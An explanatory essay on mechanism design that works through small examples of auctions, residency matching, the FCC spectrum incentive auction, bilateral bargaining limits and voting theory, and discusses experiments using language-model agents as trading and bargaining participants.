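# Empirical mechanism design for interactions among AI agents, beyond auctions and matching markets

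## Mechanisms, incentives and the idea of testing rules by experiment

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested people to a good outcome. A designer starts from a goal, such as getting radio licences to the firms that can make most use of them, and works back to rules under which the participants' own choices achieve it. The theory extends to voting, taxation, regulation and contracts, but most of its detailed practical successes are in auctions and in matching markets, such as the one that assigns new doctors to hospitals. In empirical mechanism design, a younger approach, the designer runs or simulates an interaction under several sets of rules, estimates how strategic participants would behave under each, and keeps the rules that score best. Software agents built on language models make such trials inexpensive to run, and people have also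 begun to use these agents to bargain on their behalf. Experiments might therefore find good rules for kinds of interaction that no theorem covers.

### Two flatmates and a bathroom

Ana and Ben share a flat, and one of them has to clean the bathroom on Sunday. Avoiding the job is worth between £0 and £30 to each of them, with every amount equally likely, and neither knows the other's figure. Economists call this kind of private information a party's *type*. A coin toss would give the job to the person who minds more half the time, so each writes a bid on a slip of paper instead. The higher bidder avoids the job and pays the other a third of the winning bid. Vorobeychik, Reeves and Wellman (2012), in *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, analysed this rule as one of a family of "shared-good auctions" for two people choosing between two options.

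The slips and the payment rule together make a *mechanism*. Leonid Hurwicz began the field with his work of 1960. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), he used the word for any system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. A *strategy* is a party's plan for what to do given its type, such as "write down my true figure" or "write down two thirds of it". Strategies are in *equilibrium* when no party can gain by changing only its own strategy.

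Honest bidding is an equilibrium here. Suppose Ben bids honestly, Ana's true figure is *t* and she writes *b*. Compared with cleaning the bathroom unpaid, her expected gain in pounds is 5 + *bt*/30 − *b*²/60, which peaks at *b* = *t*.

*Strategy-proofness* is a stricter condition, under which telling the truth must be at least as good as any other report, whatever the others do. The slips are not strategy-proof. If Ana's figure is £24 and she glimpses £9 on Ben's slip, she should write £9.01 and pay about £3, instead of writing £24 and paying £8. A coin toss is strategy-proof because it ignores reports. A rule under which the higher bidder pays the lower bid to the landlord is also strategy-proof, but the payment then goes to someone outside the flat.

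That matters for *budget balance*, the condition that payments in cover payments out. Under the slips the two are equal, because Ben receives whatever Ana pays. The landlord's version leaves a surplus, and if the flatmates give it to the loser, the loser has a reason to inflate the bid. The Clarke–Groves mechanisms, a family of strategy-proof rules for deciding on shared projects, generally have the same problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that sharing out their surplus destroys the incentive to be truthful, while throwing it away is inefficient.

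A mechanism is *individually rational* if no party is worse off for joining, which depends on what would happen otherwise. If the alternative is a coin toss, worth *t*/2, the slips meet this condition, because an honest bidder expects 5 + *t*²/60, which is more than *t*/2 at every possible *t*. The difference is smallest at *t* = £15, where the bidder expects £8.75 from the slips and £7.50 from the coin toss.

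*Welfare* is the total or weighted benefit to the parties. Payments between Ana and Ben cancel out in the total, so only the choice of cleaner affects it. The total averages £20 with the slips and £15 with the coin. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure*, part of a course on cooperation among AI systems, contrasts this "utilitarian" sum with an "egalitarian" measure that counts only the worst-off party.

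### The revelation principle

Suppose the flatmates change the rule so that the winner pays half the winning bid. Honesty is no longer an equilibrium. By a theorem of Vorobeychik and colleagues, each flatmate now bids two thirds of their true figure, so the winner pays a third of theirs, and the outcome is the same as under the honest rule.

This is a small case of the *revelation principle*, the result that a mechanism in which parties report their types truthfully can achieve whatever any other mechanism achieves in equilibrium. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) proves it by imagining a trusted mediator who collects everyone's private information, works out the possibly dishonest messages each would have sent under the original rules, and applies those rules to the messages. Nobody can gain by lying to the mediator, because anyone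 who did could also have gained by departing from their strategy in the original game, which is impossible in equilibrium.

The revelation principle lets a theorist looking for the best rule consider only rules that ask people for their types. Otherwise the theorist would have to compare every conceivable scheme of messages and rounds, and could never be sure of having thought of them all. The requirement that people answer honestly becomes a set of inequalities that ordinary optimisation can handle.

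### The design problem, and two ways to solve it

Write *d* for a rule and *D* for the set of rules the designer is able to impose. The parties have types *t*, which vary from one occasion to the next. Under rule *d* they play the equilibrium strategies $s_d$, and *w* measures the benefit that results. The expected welfare of the rule is

$$W(d) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\,w(s_d(t),\, t,\, d)\,\right]$$

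and the designer's problem is to choose the *d* in *D* that makes *W*(*d*) as large as possible, usually subject to conditions such as individual rationality.

The difficult part is $s_d$, because behaviour changes when the rule does. A designer who saw honest bids under the "pay a third" rule and assumed they would continue under "pay half" would expect winners to pay half of what the job is worth to them, when they would actually pay a third. A rule may also have several equilibria, and *W*(*d*) then has no single value until someone specifies which equilibrium to expect. *Popular information*, a lay account of mechanism design on the Nobel Prize website, gives the example of ordinary double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both name prices and some equilibria involve hardly any trade.

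One approach is to prove what $s_d$ is. For the flatmates that takes a few lines of algebra, but even fairly simple problems can lack a known proof, including in auctions, where the theory is most developed. Curry, Fan and colleagues, in *Automated Mechanism Design* (2025), consider a seller who wants to maximize revenue from selling several items to several bidders in a strategy-proof auction. They report that, even when each bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, almost nothing analytical is known about the best auction, apart from the one-item case that Myerson solved in 1981 and a special case in which values take only two levels.

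The alternative is to estimate $s_d$ from play. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys two decades of this work. The analyst runs a list of strategies against one another in a simulator, records the average payoffs and treats the resulting table as a game, called an *empirical game*. The analyst then looks for a combination of strategies with low *regret*, where regret is the most any party could gain by switching to another strategy on the list. A combination with zero regret is an equilibrium of the empirical game, though the list never includes every strategy a party might try. *Empirical Mechanism Design* (Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2006) applies such estimates to the design problem, treating outcomes as a function of the rule's settings.

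Vorobeychik and colleagues (2012) tried both methods on the shared-good auction. The designer's goal was now fairness, meaning a small gap between the winner's and loser's average gains. A program picked two numbers, the shares of the winner's bid and the loser's bid that make up the payment. It then solved the resulting game approximately, scored it and tried again. In the flatmates example, the "pay a third" rule leaves a gap of £6.67 between their average gains. Algebra shows that basing the payment on the loser's bid alone cuts this to £3.33, the smallest gap possible under rules of this kind. The program found the same answer from every starting point without using the algebra. (Bids under this rule are not truthful. An equivalent truthful rule exists but cannot be expressed with these two numbers.) The researchers then changed the goal to reducing the average size of the gap on each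 occasion, which made the algebra so awkward that they gave no exact optimum. The program still found rules about a fifth better than the truthful "pay a third" rule.

So estimation matched proof where both were available, and it also gave results slightly beyond what had been proved. But there were only two players, each with a type described by a single number, which is about the easiest setting for the method.

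### What language-model agents add

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. To turn it into an *agent*, a developer wraps it in software that supplies a goal, some private information and a record of events so far, then carries out the model's reply as an action, such as a bid, an offer or a message to another party. The person or organisation the agent acts for is its *principal*. In older simulations, researchers typically had to specify how each participant would behave. A language model can respond to rules written in plain English, so trying a new rule may take little more than rewriting a paragraph of instructions and the code that settles the trades.

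*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports an experiment that changed only the rules of exchange among four AI buyers and four AI sellers. Each could trade one unit per period, with the same values and costs throughout. In a call market, where everyone submits a sealed price and a central procedure matches them, the agents realised 88.6% of the possible gains from trade. They realised 71.5% in a continuous double auction, where they arrived one by one and could accept a standing offer or post their own, and 56.4% when they were paired at random and each named one price. The experiment ran four models released in 2025 under all the rules, for 1,000 market periods in total.

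These figures describe how the models behaved when prompted, not the equilibrium behaviour that *W*(*d*) requires. Each market lasted five periods, and nobody had trained the models to trade. The ranking of the rules also depended on the model. Google's Gemini realised every available gain in the call market and 35.2% in the continuous auction, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet did better in the continuous auction than in the call market. Wording can matter too. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) starts from the observation that an agent's decisions depend on which choices it sees, in what order, and how the rules are explained. People are affected too, and often report untruthfully even under strategy-proof rules. With a language model, though, the experiment tests the explanation as well as the rules, even if the experimenter did not intend it to.

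How much this matters depends on what the agents are for. In some experiments they are stand-ins for people. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, propose using language models much as economists use the imaginary rational person of their textbooks. The researcher gives the model an endowment, information and preferences, and observes what it does. They report results qualitatively similar to those of several well-known experiments. This similarity is a weak guarantee for choosing rules, since a rule can succeed or fail on the details in which model and person differ. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an agent substituting for an individual should reflect that individual's own preferences, beliefs and ways of thinking, not just resemble people in general.

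In other experiments the agents are the actual participants whom the rules will govern, so it doesn't matter whether they behave like people. If shoppers are going to use a particular model to haggle for them, the rules have to account for that model's odd habits. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, keeping the rules of trade fixed and varying what each agent knew about the other side. In a two-resource exchange, telling agents the other's exact values, rather than only which resource it preferred, lowered the gains of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum and raised those of Claude Sonnet 5 from 72.1% to 85.6%. A designer who tested only one of these models would choose the wrong disclosure rule for the other. Such results also go out of date when principals switch models, as do results from experiments that use agents as stand-ins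 for people, and they help only where somebody has the power to set the rules. The Cooperative AI Foundation adds that whoever has that power may not want to promote cooperation.

### Interactions without a fixed menu

The bathroom example has only two possible outcomes, and each slip has one number on it. Real flatmates argue about cleaning, rent, guests and noise at the same time. They talk freely, invent compromises nobody had listed, and reopen the deal later, and any of them can move out. Here, an *arbitrary multi-party interaction* means one with no fixed list of outcomes, free-form messages, several issues at once, and parties who may leave or renegotiate.

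This is hard to handle in theory partly because there are so many possible types. Five chores make 31 possible bundles, and if each bundle can be worth any of ten amounts to Ana, she has 10³¹ possible types. A full report would not fit on a slip of paper, and a program that checks honesty type by type would never finish. Experiments avoid the enumeration by letting the parties talk, but they show only what these parties happened to do. Experiments have not reached the fully arbitrary case either. In the exchange game of Erdogan and colleagues, agents wrote free-form messages about two resources and could end without a deal, but they could only swap whole-number amounts from known stocks, and an accepted swap was final.

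To judge what such an experiment has established, it helps to know which rules the experimenter varied. A comparison of five markets, or of three levels of disclosure, doesn't show what would happen in a market or at a level that wasn't tested. It also helps to know whether the participants were people, stand-ins, the models that will really take part, or a mixture.

The results of an experiment depend on whether the players have had a chance to adapt to the rule. If Ana and Ben bid honestly in their first week under the "pay half" rule but later learn to shade their bids, the first week's payments will be a misleading guide to the rule's effects after they have adapted.

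In bargaining over a single good, the total gain is the same at any price between the seller's cost and the buyer's value, so it shows only whether the two agreed. Erdogan and colleagues therefore score a deal at price *p*, with cost *c* and value *v*, as 4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*)², so that the score also depends on how the gain is split. With a cost of 40 and a value of 80, a price of 60 scores 1, a price of 70 scores 0.75, and no deal scores 0. Chupilkin found that total gains can also hide the split in whole markets. Agents realised 66.5% of the possible gains when sellers posted take-it-or-leave-it prices and 66.2% when buyers posted them, but the buyers' share of the gains was 83.7% when sellers posted prices and 14.3% when buyers did.

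## Residency matching and spectrum auctions: why design worked there

New doctors in the United States get their first hospital jobs through a clearinghouse, the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP). After interviews, applicants rank the hospital programmes they would accept, programmes rank the applicants they would accept, and a computer matches them. Roth and Peranson, in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999), describe how they rebuilt the procedure in the 1990s, when it filled about 20,000 jobs a year. The procedure is a form of *deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley first studied formally in 1962, though the clearinghouse had been using an equivalent method since 1951.

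### Three doctors and three hospitals

Suppose Cara, Dev and Ewa are applying to City, Lake and Hill hospitals, which have one post each.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | City | Lake | Hill |
| Dev | City | Hill | Lake |
| Ewa | Hill | Lake | City |
| City | Ewa | Cara | Dev |
| Lake | Cara | Ewa | Dev |
| Hill | Dev | Ewa | Cara |

In the applicant-proposing version, each applicant starts by applying to their first choice. A hospital with several applications keeps the one it ranks highest and rejects the rest. It can still drop that applicant later if it gets an application from someone it ranks higher. Anyone without a place applies to the next hospital on their list.

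Here Cara and Dev apply to City, and Ewa applies to Hill. City keeps Cara and rejects Dev. Dev then applies to Hill, which prefers him to Ewa and drops her. Ewa applies to Lake, which has a vacancy. No applications remain, so the places become final, with Cara at City, Dev at Hill and Ewa at Lake.

This result is *stable*, meaning that no applicant and hospital would both rather have each other than what they got. Dev would prefer City, but City prefers Cara. Ewa would prefer Hill, but Hill prefers Dev. The procedure gives a stable result for any set of lists, because an applicant who prefers some hospital to their final place must already have applied there without success, and a hospital only swaps one applicant for another it likes better.

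Applicants also cannot gain by misreporting their preferences. Listing City first did not hurt Dev's chances at Hill, which took him over Ewa even though she had applied there first. No other list would have got him into City, since Cara applies there whatever he writes.

The general proof starts by supposing that a false list gets an applicant a post P that they prefer to the one their truthful list gets them. The resulting assignment would still be stable if the applicant listed only P, because shortening the list adds no objections. Suppose instead that the applicant reports truthfully but stops the list at P. Under the full truthful list, they were rejected for P and every post above it, so the shortened list leaves them with no post. That assignment would also remain stable if they listed only P. The same lists would then have two stable assignments, only one of which gives the applicant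 a post. This contradicts a theorem that all stable assignments in a simple market give posts to the same people, so no such false list can exist.

### Redesigning the residency match

The residency clearinghouse exists because the market broke down without one. Hospitals and students made deals earlier and earlier to get ahead of their rivals, and by the 1940s they were typically signing contracts two years before the job began. The clearinghouse replaced these early deals in the early 1950s, with hospitals doing most of the proposing under its procedure.

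With the lists above, if the hospitals make the offers, each gets its first choice immediately, so Ewa goes to City, Cara to Lake and Dev to Hill. This assignment is also stable, but Cara and Ewa both do worse than before. Cara can do better by listing only City. She then rejects Lake's offer, Lake makes an offer to Ewa, who prefers it to City, and City makes an offer to Cara. This is risky, because Cara would have had no job if City had not made her an offer.

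By the mid-1990s many students suspected that the NRMP favoured hospitals, and were discussing how to game it. The American Medical Student Association and Public Citizen's Health Research Group called for changes. In autumn 1995 the NRMP's board commissioned a new procedure and a comparison with the old one.

Theory couldn't settle which was better, largely because of couples. Doctors who are married to each other may want jobs in the same city, so they submit a joint list of pairs of posts. Suppose a hospital turns someone away to keep one member of a couple, and the other member then loses their place elsewhere. The couple moves on to its next pair, and the first hospital now wants the doctor it rejected. With couples, there may be no stable assignment at all. No procedure can both find a stable assignment whenever one exists and guarantee that participants do best by reporting their true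 preferences. Roth had done some of the theoretical work on this difficulty. In socialscience.international's *Alvin Roth On Matching Markets, Economic Engineering, & How Economics Has Changed*, he says of couples, "In my new role as a market designer, they would become my problem."

About 4% of applicants took part as couples, and some second-year posts required a separate first-year post, among other complications. Roth and Peranson therefore ran both procedures on the lists that people had submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996. The new procedure found a stable assignment every time. They also varied the order in which it processed applicants, which the theory left open. The order hardly affected the results (at most 12 of 22,937 applicants got a different job), but the program got stuck in loops least often when it handled couples last, so they chose that order.

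Switching to the applicant-proposing version changed the outcome for only 14 to 21 applicants a year, about one in a thousand, and most of them did better.

That comparison holds the lists fixed, but people may submit different lists under a different rule. Testing every possible false list for every applicant would have taken far too long, so Roth and Peranson looked for an upper limit on how many applicants could gain by lying. They cut each applicant's list just above the post the applicant had received and ran the match again. They then restored the lists of those who hadn't gained and repeated the process until everyone whose list was still cut had gained. The upper limit on applicants who could have gained by shortening their lists was between 11 and 22 a year under the old procedure, and between 0 and 9 under the new one.

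The submitted lists may already have been strategic, so Roth and Peranson simulated markets in which they knew everyone's true preferences. When 1,000 applicants with uncorrelated preferences could each interview for all 1,000 posts, over 90% would get different jobs depending on which side proposed. When more than 10,000 applicants had 15 interviews each, fewer than 0.1% would. So the choice of procedure affects few people in a large market where each applicant interviews at only a few hospitals, which would have been hard to predict from the existing theorems.

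The board voted unanimously for the applicant-proposing version in May 1997, and the first match under it took place in March 1998. Student organisations had lobbied hard for it. One argument for it was that the few applicants affected might care a great deal whether they lived in Seattle or Miami, while a hospital might see little difference between its 7th and 17th candidates.

### The second-price auction

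In the landlord's version of the flatmates' auction, the higher bidder pays the lower bid. This is a *second-price auction*, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) traces it to William Vickrey's 1961 work.

The rule is strategy-proof, meaning that truthful bidding is a *dominant strategy*. For example, a bidder values the item at £24, and the highest rival bid is *h*. The bidder cannot change *h* and pays *h* if they win. If *h* is below £24, a bid of £24 wins at a profit. A higher bid would win at the same price, and a lower bid would either do the same or lose a profitable purchase. If *h* is above £24, a bid of £24 loses, and winning would require paying more than the item is worth to the bidder. If *h* is exactly £24, winning and losing are equally good.

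### Buying back television channels

From March 2016 to March 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the US airwaves, took bids in an "incentive auction" to move frequencies from television to mobile internet. *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2017) explains why private deals were unlikely to achieve this. Mobile companies need large continuous blocks of spectrum, so a buyer would have needed an agreement with every station in a block, and each station could have demanded an exorbitant price because its refusal would hold up the whole deal.

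In 2012, Congress removed a station's power to hold out by refusing to sell. The new law guaranteed each station a channel free of interference, but not necessarily the channel it already had. The FCC could now move a station that refused to sell, and pay another station in the area to make room.

The FCC bought licences through a descending clock auction. It started by quoting each station a high price, which the station could accept or leave the auction and keep its right to broadcast. The FCC's software then checked each station still in the auction, in turn, to see whether it could fit into the remaining channels along with all those that had left. If so, the FCC quoted it a lower price, and the station could again accept or leave. If not, its price froze, and the station received that amount if the sale went ahead.

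Suppose a licence is worth $40 million to its owner. The owner should accept any quote above $40 million and leave once the quote falls below it. Staying longer risks having to sell for too little, and leaving earlier gives up a possible profit. This reasoning applies to an owner with one station, but a company with several could sometimes gain by keeping one on air, if that made the others harder to fit into the remaining channels and froze their prices at a higher level.

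Checking whether a station fits is a hard computing problem, similar to colouring a map so that no two neighbours share a colour, and no known method is fast in every case. The FCC's data covered 2,990 stations in the United States and Canada and about 2.6 million combinations of stations and channels that would cause interference. An auction could need tens of thousands of checks, each finished within minutes. The checks had to run in sequence because each depended on earlier results. The solver that Newman and colleagues built completed more than 95% of the checks in simulated auctions. When it ran out of time, the auction treated the station as one that did not fit. This could cost the FCC money, because the price stopped falling too soon, but it couldn't leave a station without a channel.

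Meanwhile, a second auction sold the cleared spectrum to mobile companies. If their bids did not cover the cost of paying and moving the stations, the FCC reduced the amount of spectrum it was trying to clear and ran both auctions again.

The auction cleared 84 megahertz, the width of 14 television channels, and 70 megahertz of that went into new licences. According to Epstein's *Remarks of Gary M Epstein, Chair* (2017), a speech by the head of the FCC's auction task force, 175 stations had winning bids. Thirty of them moved to a lower frequency band and 145 gave up their channels, though 133 of those planned to keep broadcasting by sharing a channel with another station. Another 957 stations that had sold nothing had to change channel.

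The FCC's *Incentive Auction Closing and Channel Reassignment Public Notice* (2017) gives the official figures. Mobile companies bid $19.77 billion, or $19.32 billion after discounts for small businesses and rural providers. Stations received $10.05 billion, and up to $1.75 billion went to reimburse the costs of moving channels. At least $7.31 billion was left to reduce the federal deficit, which implies that running the auction cost about $207 million. These figures show that the auction worked and paid for itself, but not how close it came to the best possible allocation, because nobody outside the stations knows what their licences were worth to them.

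Simulations give some evidence on that point. Newman and colleagues simulated the buying auction and found that its design produced nearly optimal results in a restricted setting where they could compute the best answer, and did substantially better than the alternatives they tried at national scale. They had also developed the solver by experiment, using a program to search for the combination of eight algorithms that did best on data from simulated auctions. Before the real auction, Kearns and Dworkin (2014), in *A Computational Study of Feasible Repackings in the FCC Incentive Auctions*, had used the FCC's interference data to study how much spectrum could be cleared under different assumptions about which stations took part. Their analysis didn't depend on the auction rules, so it separated the limits set by physics from those set by the design.

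Laboratory tests with human bidders go back to the FCC's spectrum auctions of the 1990s. Charles Plott's *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* (1997) describes their use for the FCC's auction of licences for personal communications services, an early form of digital mobile telephony. According to McAfee and Wilkie's *Markets and Coordination*, economists designing markets normally combine game theory with experiments, interviews and studies of existing markets, then stress-test the candidate rules.

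### What made both problems manageable

The two markets look very different, but they had five features in common that made them easier to design for.

| Condition | Residency match | Buying television licences |
|---|---|---|
| Known set of outcomes | Assignments of applicants to advertised posts | Each station sells, changes band or keeps a channel |
| Short reports | One ranked list | Yes or no to each price |
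| One-off play | Most doctors go through it once | A station gives up its channel once |
| An operator who enforces the result | The NRMP | The FCC, which controls the licences |
| A settled objective | A stable result that is as good as possible for applicants | Clear as much spectrum as mobile companies will pay for |

None of these conditions held perfectly. Couples had to submit longer rankings, since two doctors who each interview at ten programmes have up to 100 pairs to rank. Including couples also meant that a stable result was no longer guaranteed, and the designers went ahead on experimental evidence that failures would be rare. Programmes return to the match every year, and no stable procedure can make honest ranking safe for both programmes and applicants. Mobile companies also return for later auctions. The FCC closed another spectrum auction in 2026, with winning bids above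 $3.5 billion, and has a further one due by July 2027.

Enforcement also had limits. A clearinghouse can ask people to commit to the result, but a hospital and an applicant who prefer each other to their assigned matches have a reason to bypass it. Roth and Peranson report that clearinghouses have mostly succeeded when their results were stable, citing field studies and a laboratory experiment. A stable result therefore needs less enforcement. The FCC had legal power over licences, but it needed stations to volunteer.

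The incentive auction's designers had to create some of the conditions themselves. According to Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2017), in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation*, the designers had to decide what rights broadcasters held, what goods were for sale and in what quantities, and even some of the objectives. Before the 2012 law, the possible outcomes were a complicated mix of private deals rather than a defined list. The auction also had to pay for itself, which meant that some worthwhile trades might not happen. Impossibility theorems show that no rule for two-sided trade can always avoid this kind of loss.

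So a new problem doesn't have to satisfy all five conditions from the start. But somebody needs either the authority to impose the missing ones, as Congress did for television, or evidence that their absence does little harm, as Roth and Peranson had for couples.

### People who misreport anyway

People don't always report their preferences truthfully, even when a mechanism provably makes truthfulness their best strategy. *Engineering Simplicity* notes that bidders in laboratory second-price auctions have long departed from their true values. For *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match* (2018), Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek recruited 1,714 medical students who had just taken part in the real match. They gave the students a similar matching task online, with money at stake, and 23% misreported their preferences.

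Much less than a career was at stake there, but Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found the same behaviour in a real match, for graduate places in psychology in Israel (*The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, 2021). Applicants could rank the same programme twice, once with a scholarship and once without. The scholarship came with no conditions, so applicants had no good reason to prefer the unfunded place. But about a fifth of those who ranked such programmes either put the unfunded place higher or left the funded one off their list.

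Some of these misreports are harmless, for instance if the applicant would never have won the scholarship. They are still a problem for anyone who treats submitted lists as true preferences, as Roth and Peranson did in most of their experiments. In their simulated markets, applicants had few opportunities to gain by lying, but people who misunderstand the rules may lie anyway.

One response is to make the best strategy easier to see. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017), Shengwu Li proposed a stricter test than strategy-proofness. Honest play is *obviously* dominant if, compared with any alternative strategy from the first point where the two differ, its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the alternative's best.

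The sealed second-price auction fails this test. Suppose Ana values an item at £24. If she bids £24, her worst outcome is losing the auction and gaining nothing. If she bids £30, her best outcome is gaining nearly £24, which happens when the others bid almost nothing. Bidding £24 is still the better choice, but to see why, she has to compare the two bids separately for each set of bids the others might make.

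Now suppose the price starts low and rises until only one bidder remains. At £10, Ana can leave and gain nothing, or stay, planning to leave at £24, and at worst also gain nothing. Above £24, she gains nothing by leaving and can only lose money by staying. She never has to think about the other bidders. People play better in these rising-price auctions, according to Li's experiments and later work that *Engineering Simplicity* cites. The FCC's falling prices gave the owner of a single television station a similarly easy choice.

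Matching is harder to simplify in this way. Deferred acceptance can run step by step, with applicants making choices as it goes instead of submitting a full list. *Engineering Simplicity*, which tested language models, had to restrict how the schools in its experiment ranked students so that this version would pass Li's test. The restriction rules out certain cycles in the rankings, and the rankings of the three hospitals above contain one: City ranks Ewa above Cara and Cara above Dev, while Hill ranks Dev above Ewa.

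## Bargaining and committee decisions: what the theory cannot deliver

Even when two people only have to agree on the price of a bicycle, no set of rules can guarantee a sale every time the buyer values it more than the seller does, unless someone outside the deal puts in money.

### One buyer and one seller

Suppose Ana is selling her bicycle and Raj may want it. The bicycle is worth *c* to her and *v* to him. Each knows only their own value, and each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, in hundreds of pounds. Trading gains them *v* − *c* in total, so they should trade whenever *v* is greater than *c*. If every such trade went ahead, the average gain would be 1/6, or £16.67, counting cases with no worthwhile trade as zero.

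*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves an impossibility result for cases where the seller's cost *c* and the buyer's value *v* are independent, each can fall anywhere within its range, and the ranges overlap. No mechanism then has an equilibrium in which the parties trade exactly when *v* exceeds *c*, both are willing to take part once they know their own figures, and the payments balance without outside money. The result can fail when only certain values are possible. If Ana's cost could only be £10 or £40 and Raj's value only £0 or £30, a fixed price of £20 would bring about every worthwhile trade.

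The difficulty is that honesty costs money. Raj has no reason to lie if his own report doesn't affect what he pays, so the rule could charge him the lowest value he could have reported and still got the bicycle, which is *c*. For the same reason, it could pay Ana the highest cost she could have reported and still sold, which is *v*. If *c* is £40 and *v* is £60, Raj pays £40, Ana receives £60, and someone has to supply the missing £20. The shortfall always equals the whole gain from the trade, so it averages £16.67. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that every efficient scheme needs a subsidy of at least

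$$\int F_c(t)\,\bigl(1-F_v(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

where $F_c(t)$ is the chance that the seller's cost is below *t* and $1-F_v(t)$ is the chance that the buyer's value is above it. For the bicycle this is the integral of *t*(1 − *t*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6, so no efficient scheme is cheaper than this one.

Without a subsidy, the rule has to give up some trades, and it does best to give up the ones with the smallest gains. The best feasible mechanism trades only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4, or £25. Writing *d* for the difference, the average gain is

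$$\int_{1/4}^{1} d\,(1-d)\,\mathrm{d}d = \frac{9}{64}$$

or £14.06, about 84% of the full gain. This rule blocks 44% of the worthwhile trades.

A simple bargaining game achieves this. Ana and Raj each name a price at the same time, and if his is at least as high as hers, they trade at the midpoint. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which the seller asks for two thirds of her cost plus £25, and the buyer offers two thirds of his value plus £8.33. With a cost of £40, Ana asks for £51.67. If the bicycle is worth £60 to Raj, he offers £48.33, so they don't trade and lose a £20 gain. If it is worth £70 to him, he offers £55 and they trade at £53.33. Ana asks for more than her cost and Raj offers less than his value because each accepts some risk of losing the deal to get a better price.

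More elaborate bargaining can't raise the limit, because the revelation principle extends it to every game Ana and Raj could play. In the single-good game of Erdogan and colleagues, language models took turns sending messages, with one standing offer that either side could replace and the other could accept. If Ana and Raj bargained this way, their average gain in equilibrium would still be at most £14.06, however long they took.

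| Rule for the bicycle | Average gain | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Trade whenever *v* exceeds *c*, with a subsidy | £16.67 | 100% |
| Best rule without a subsidy | £14.06 | 84% |
| A coin toss decides who names a take-it-or-leave-it price | £12.50 | 75% |
| Fixed price of £50 | £12.50 | 75% |
| Most profitable rule for a middleman | £8.33 | 50% |

The middleman in the last row controls the sale and wants to maximise their own profit. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that this middleman would block every trade with a gain below £50. The middleman would also keep half of the total gain from the trades that went ahead.

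A subsidy would make full efficiency possible, but it would cost an average of £16.67 to raise the gains from trade by £2.60. The money would go to Ana and Raj, not to waste, but somebody would have to provide it. A website could try to recover it by charging each of them £8.33 to take part. But a buyer expects to gain *v*²/2 from the subsidised scheme, so anyone who valued the bicycle at less than about £41 would stay away. The fee would work only if people had to sign up before they knew what the bicycle was worth to them, or could be forced to join.

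The bathroom auction was efficient, voluntary and self-financing because neither flatmate started with the right to avoid the job. Carroll (2018), in *Design for Weakly Structured Environments*, notes that efficient agreements become possible again when the parties' fallback positions are symmetric enough. If Ana had owned the right to skip cleaning, Ben would have faced the same problem as Raj.

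### A committee with three options

Payments at least let people show how much they want something, but committees usually have to decide without them. Suppose three people who run an allotment site can afford one improvement.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | Shed | Pond | Fence |
| Hal | Pond | Fence | Shed |
| Ines | Fence | Shed | Pond |

The secretary uses their rankings to hold two majority votes, first between the shed and the pond, then between the winner and the fence. With honest rankings, the shed beats the pond and then loses to the fence, which is Gita's last choice. The pond is her second choice, and if she falsely ranks it first, it beats the shed and then the fence.

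A different voting rule would not solve the problem. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner from the members' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and members may hold any ranking, the only strategy-proof rules of this kind are dictatorships, in which one particular member's first choice always wins.

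The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that somebody will sometimes gain by lying under any other rule, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how easily that person could tell that lying would help. To tell whether lying would help her, Gita needed to know how Hal and Ines would vote.

Dropping any of the assumptions can make a strategy-proof rule possible. With only two options, majority voting is strategy-proof. Limiting the possible preferences also helps. If the allotment holders are choosing how much to spend, and each prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, they can adopt the middle proposal. Someone who wants to spend £500 when the others want £100 and £200 can't raise the result above £200 by asking for £900. Preferences are also limited in residency matching, where applicants care only about their own post, so the theorem doesn't apply.

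Drawing one ballot at random is also strategy-proof, but it can impose an option that everyone else hates. If members can pay, the designer can again use the Clarke–Groves mechanisms, but the surplus can't be shared among members without risking their incentive to be honest. A designer can also require only that honesty be an equilibrium, rather than a dominant strategy, as Myerson and Satterthwaite did.

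### What jurors and negotiators know

Both theorems assume that each party knows what it wants and could write it down. Carroll argues that this is unrealistic for many of the problems economists hope to work on, such as legislative bargaining, court decisions and international negotiations. Standard models of juries give each juror one piece of evidence about which of two possibilities is true. Real jurors have evidence from several sources, along with views on which sources are credible and how to interpret them. One juror may know that a witness has lied before, and another may know that the lie was meant to protect a child. Negotiators likewise have private information about the issues, the negotiating process and the strength of their own position.

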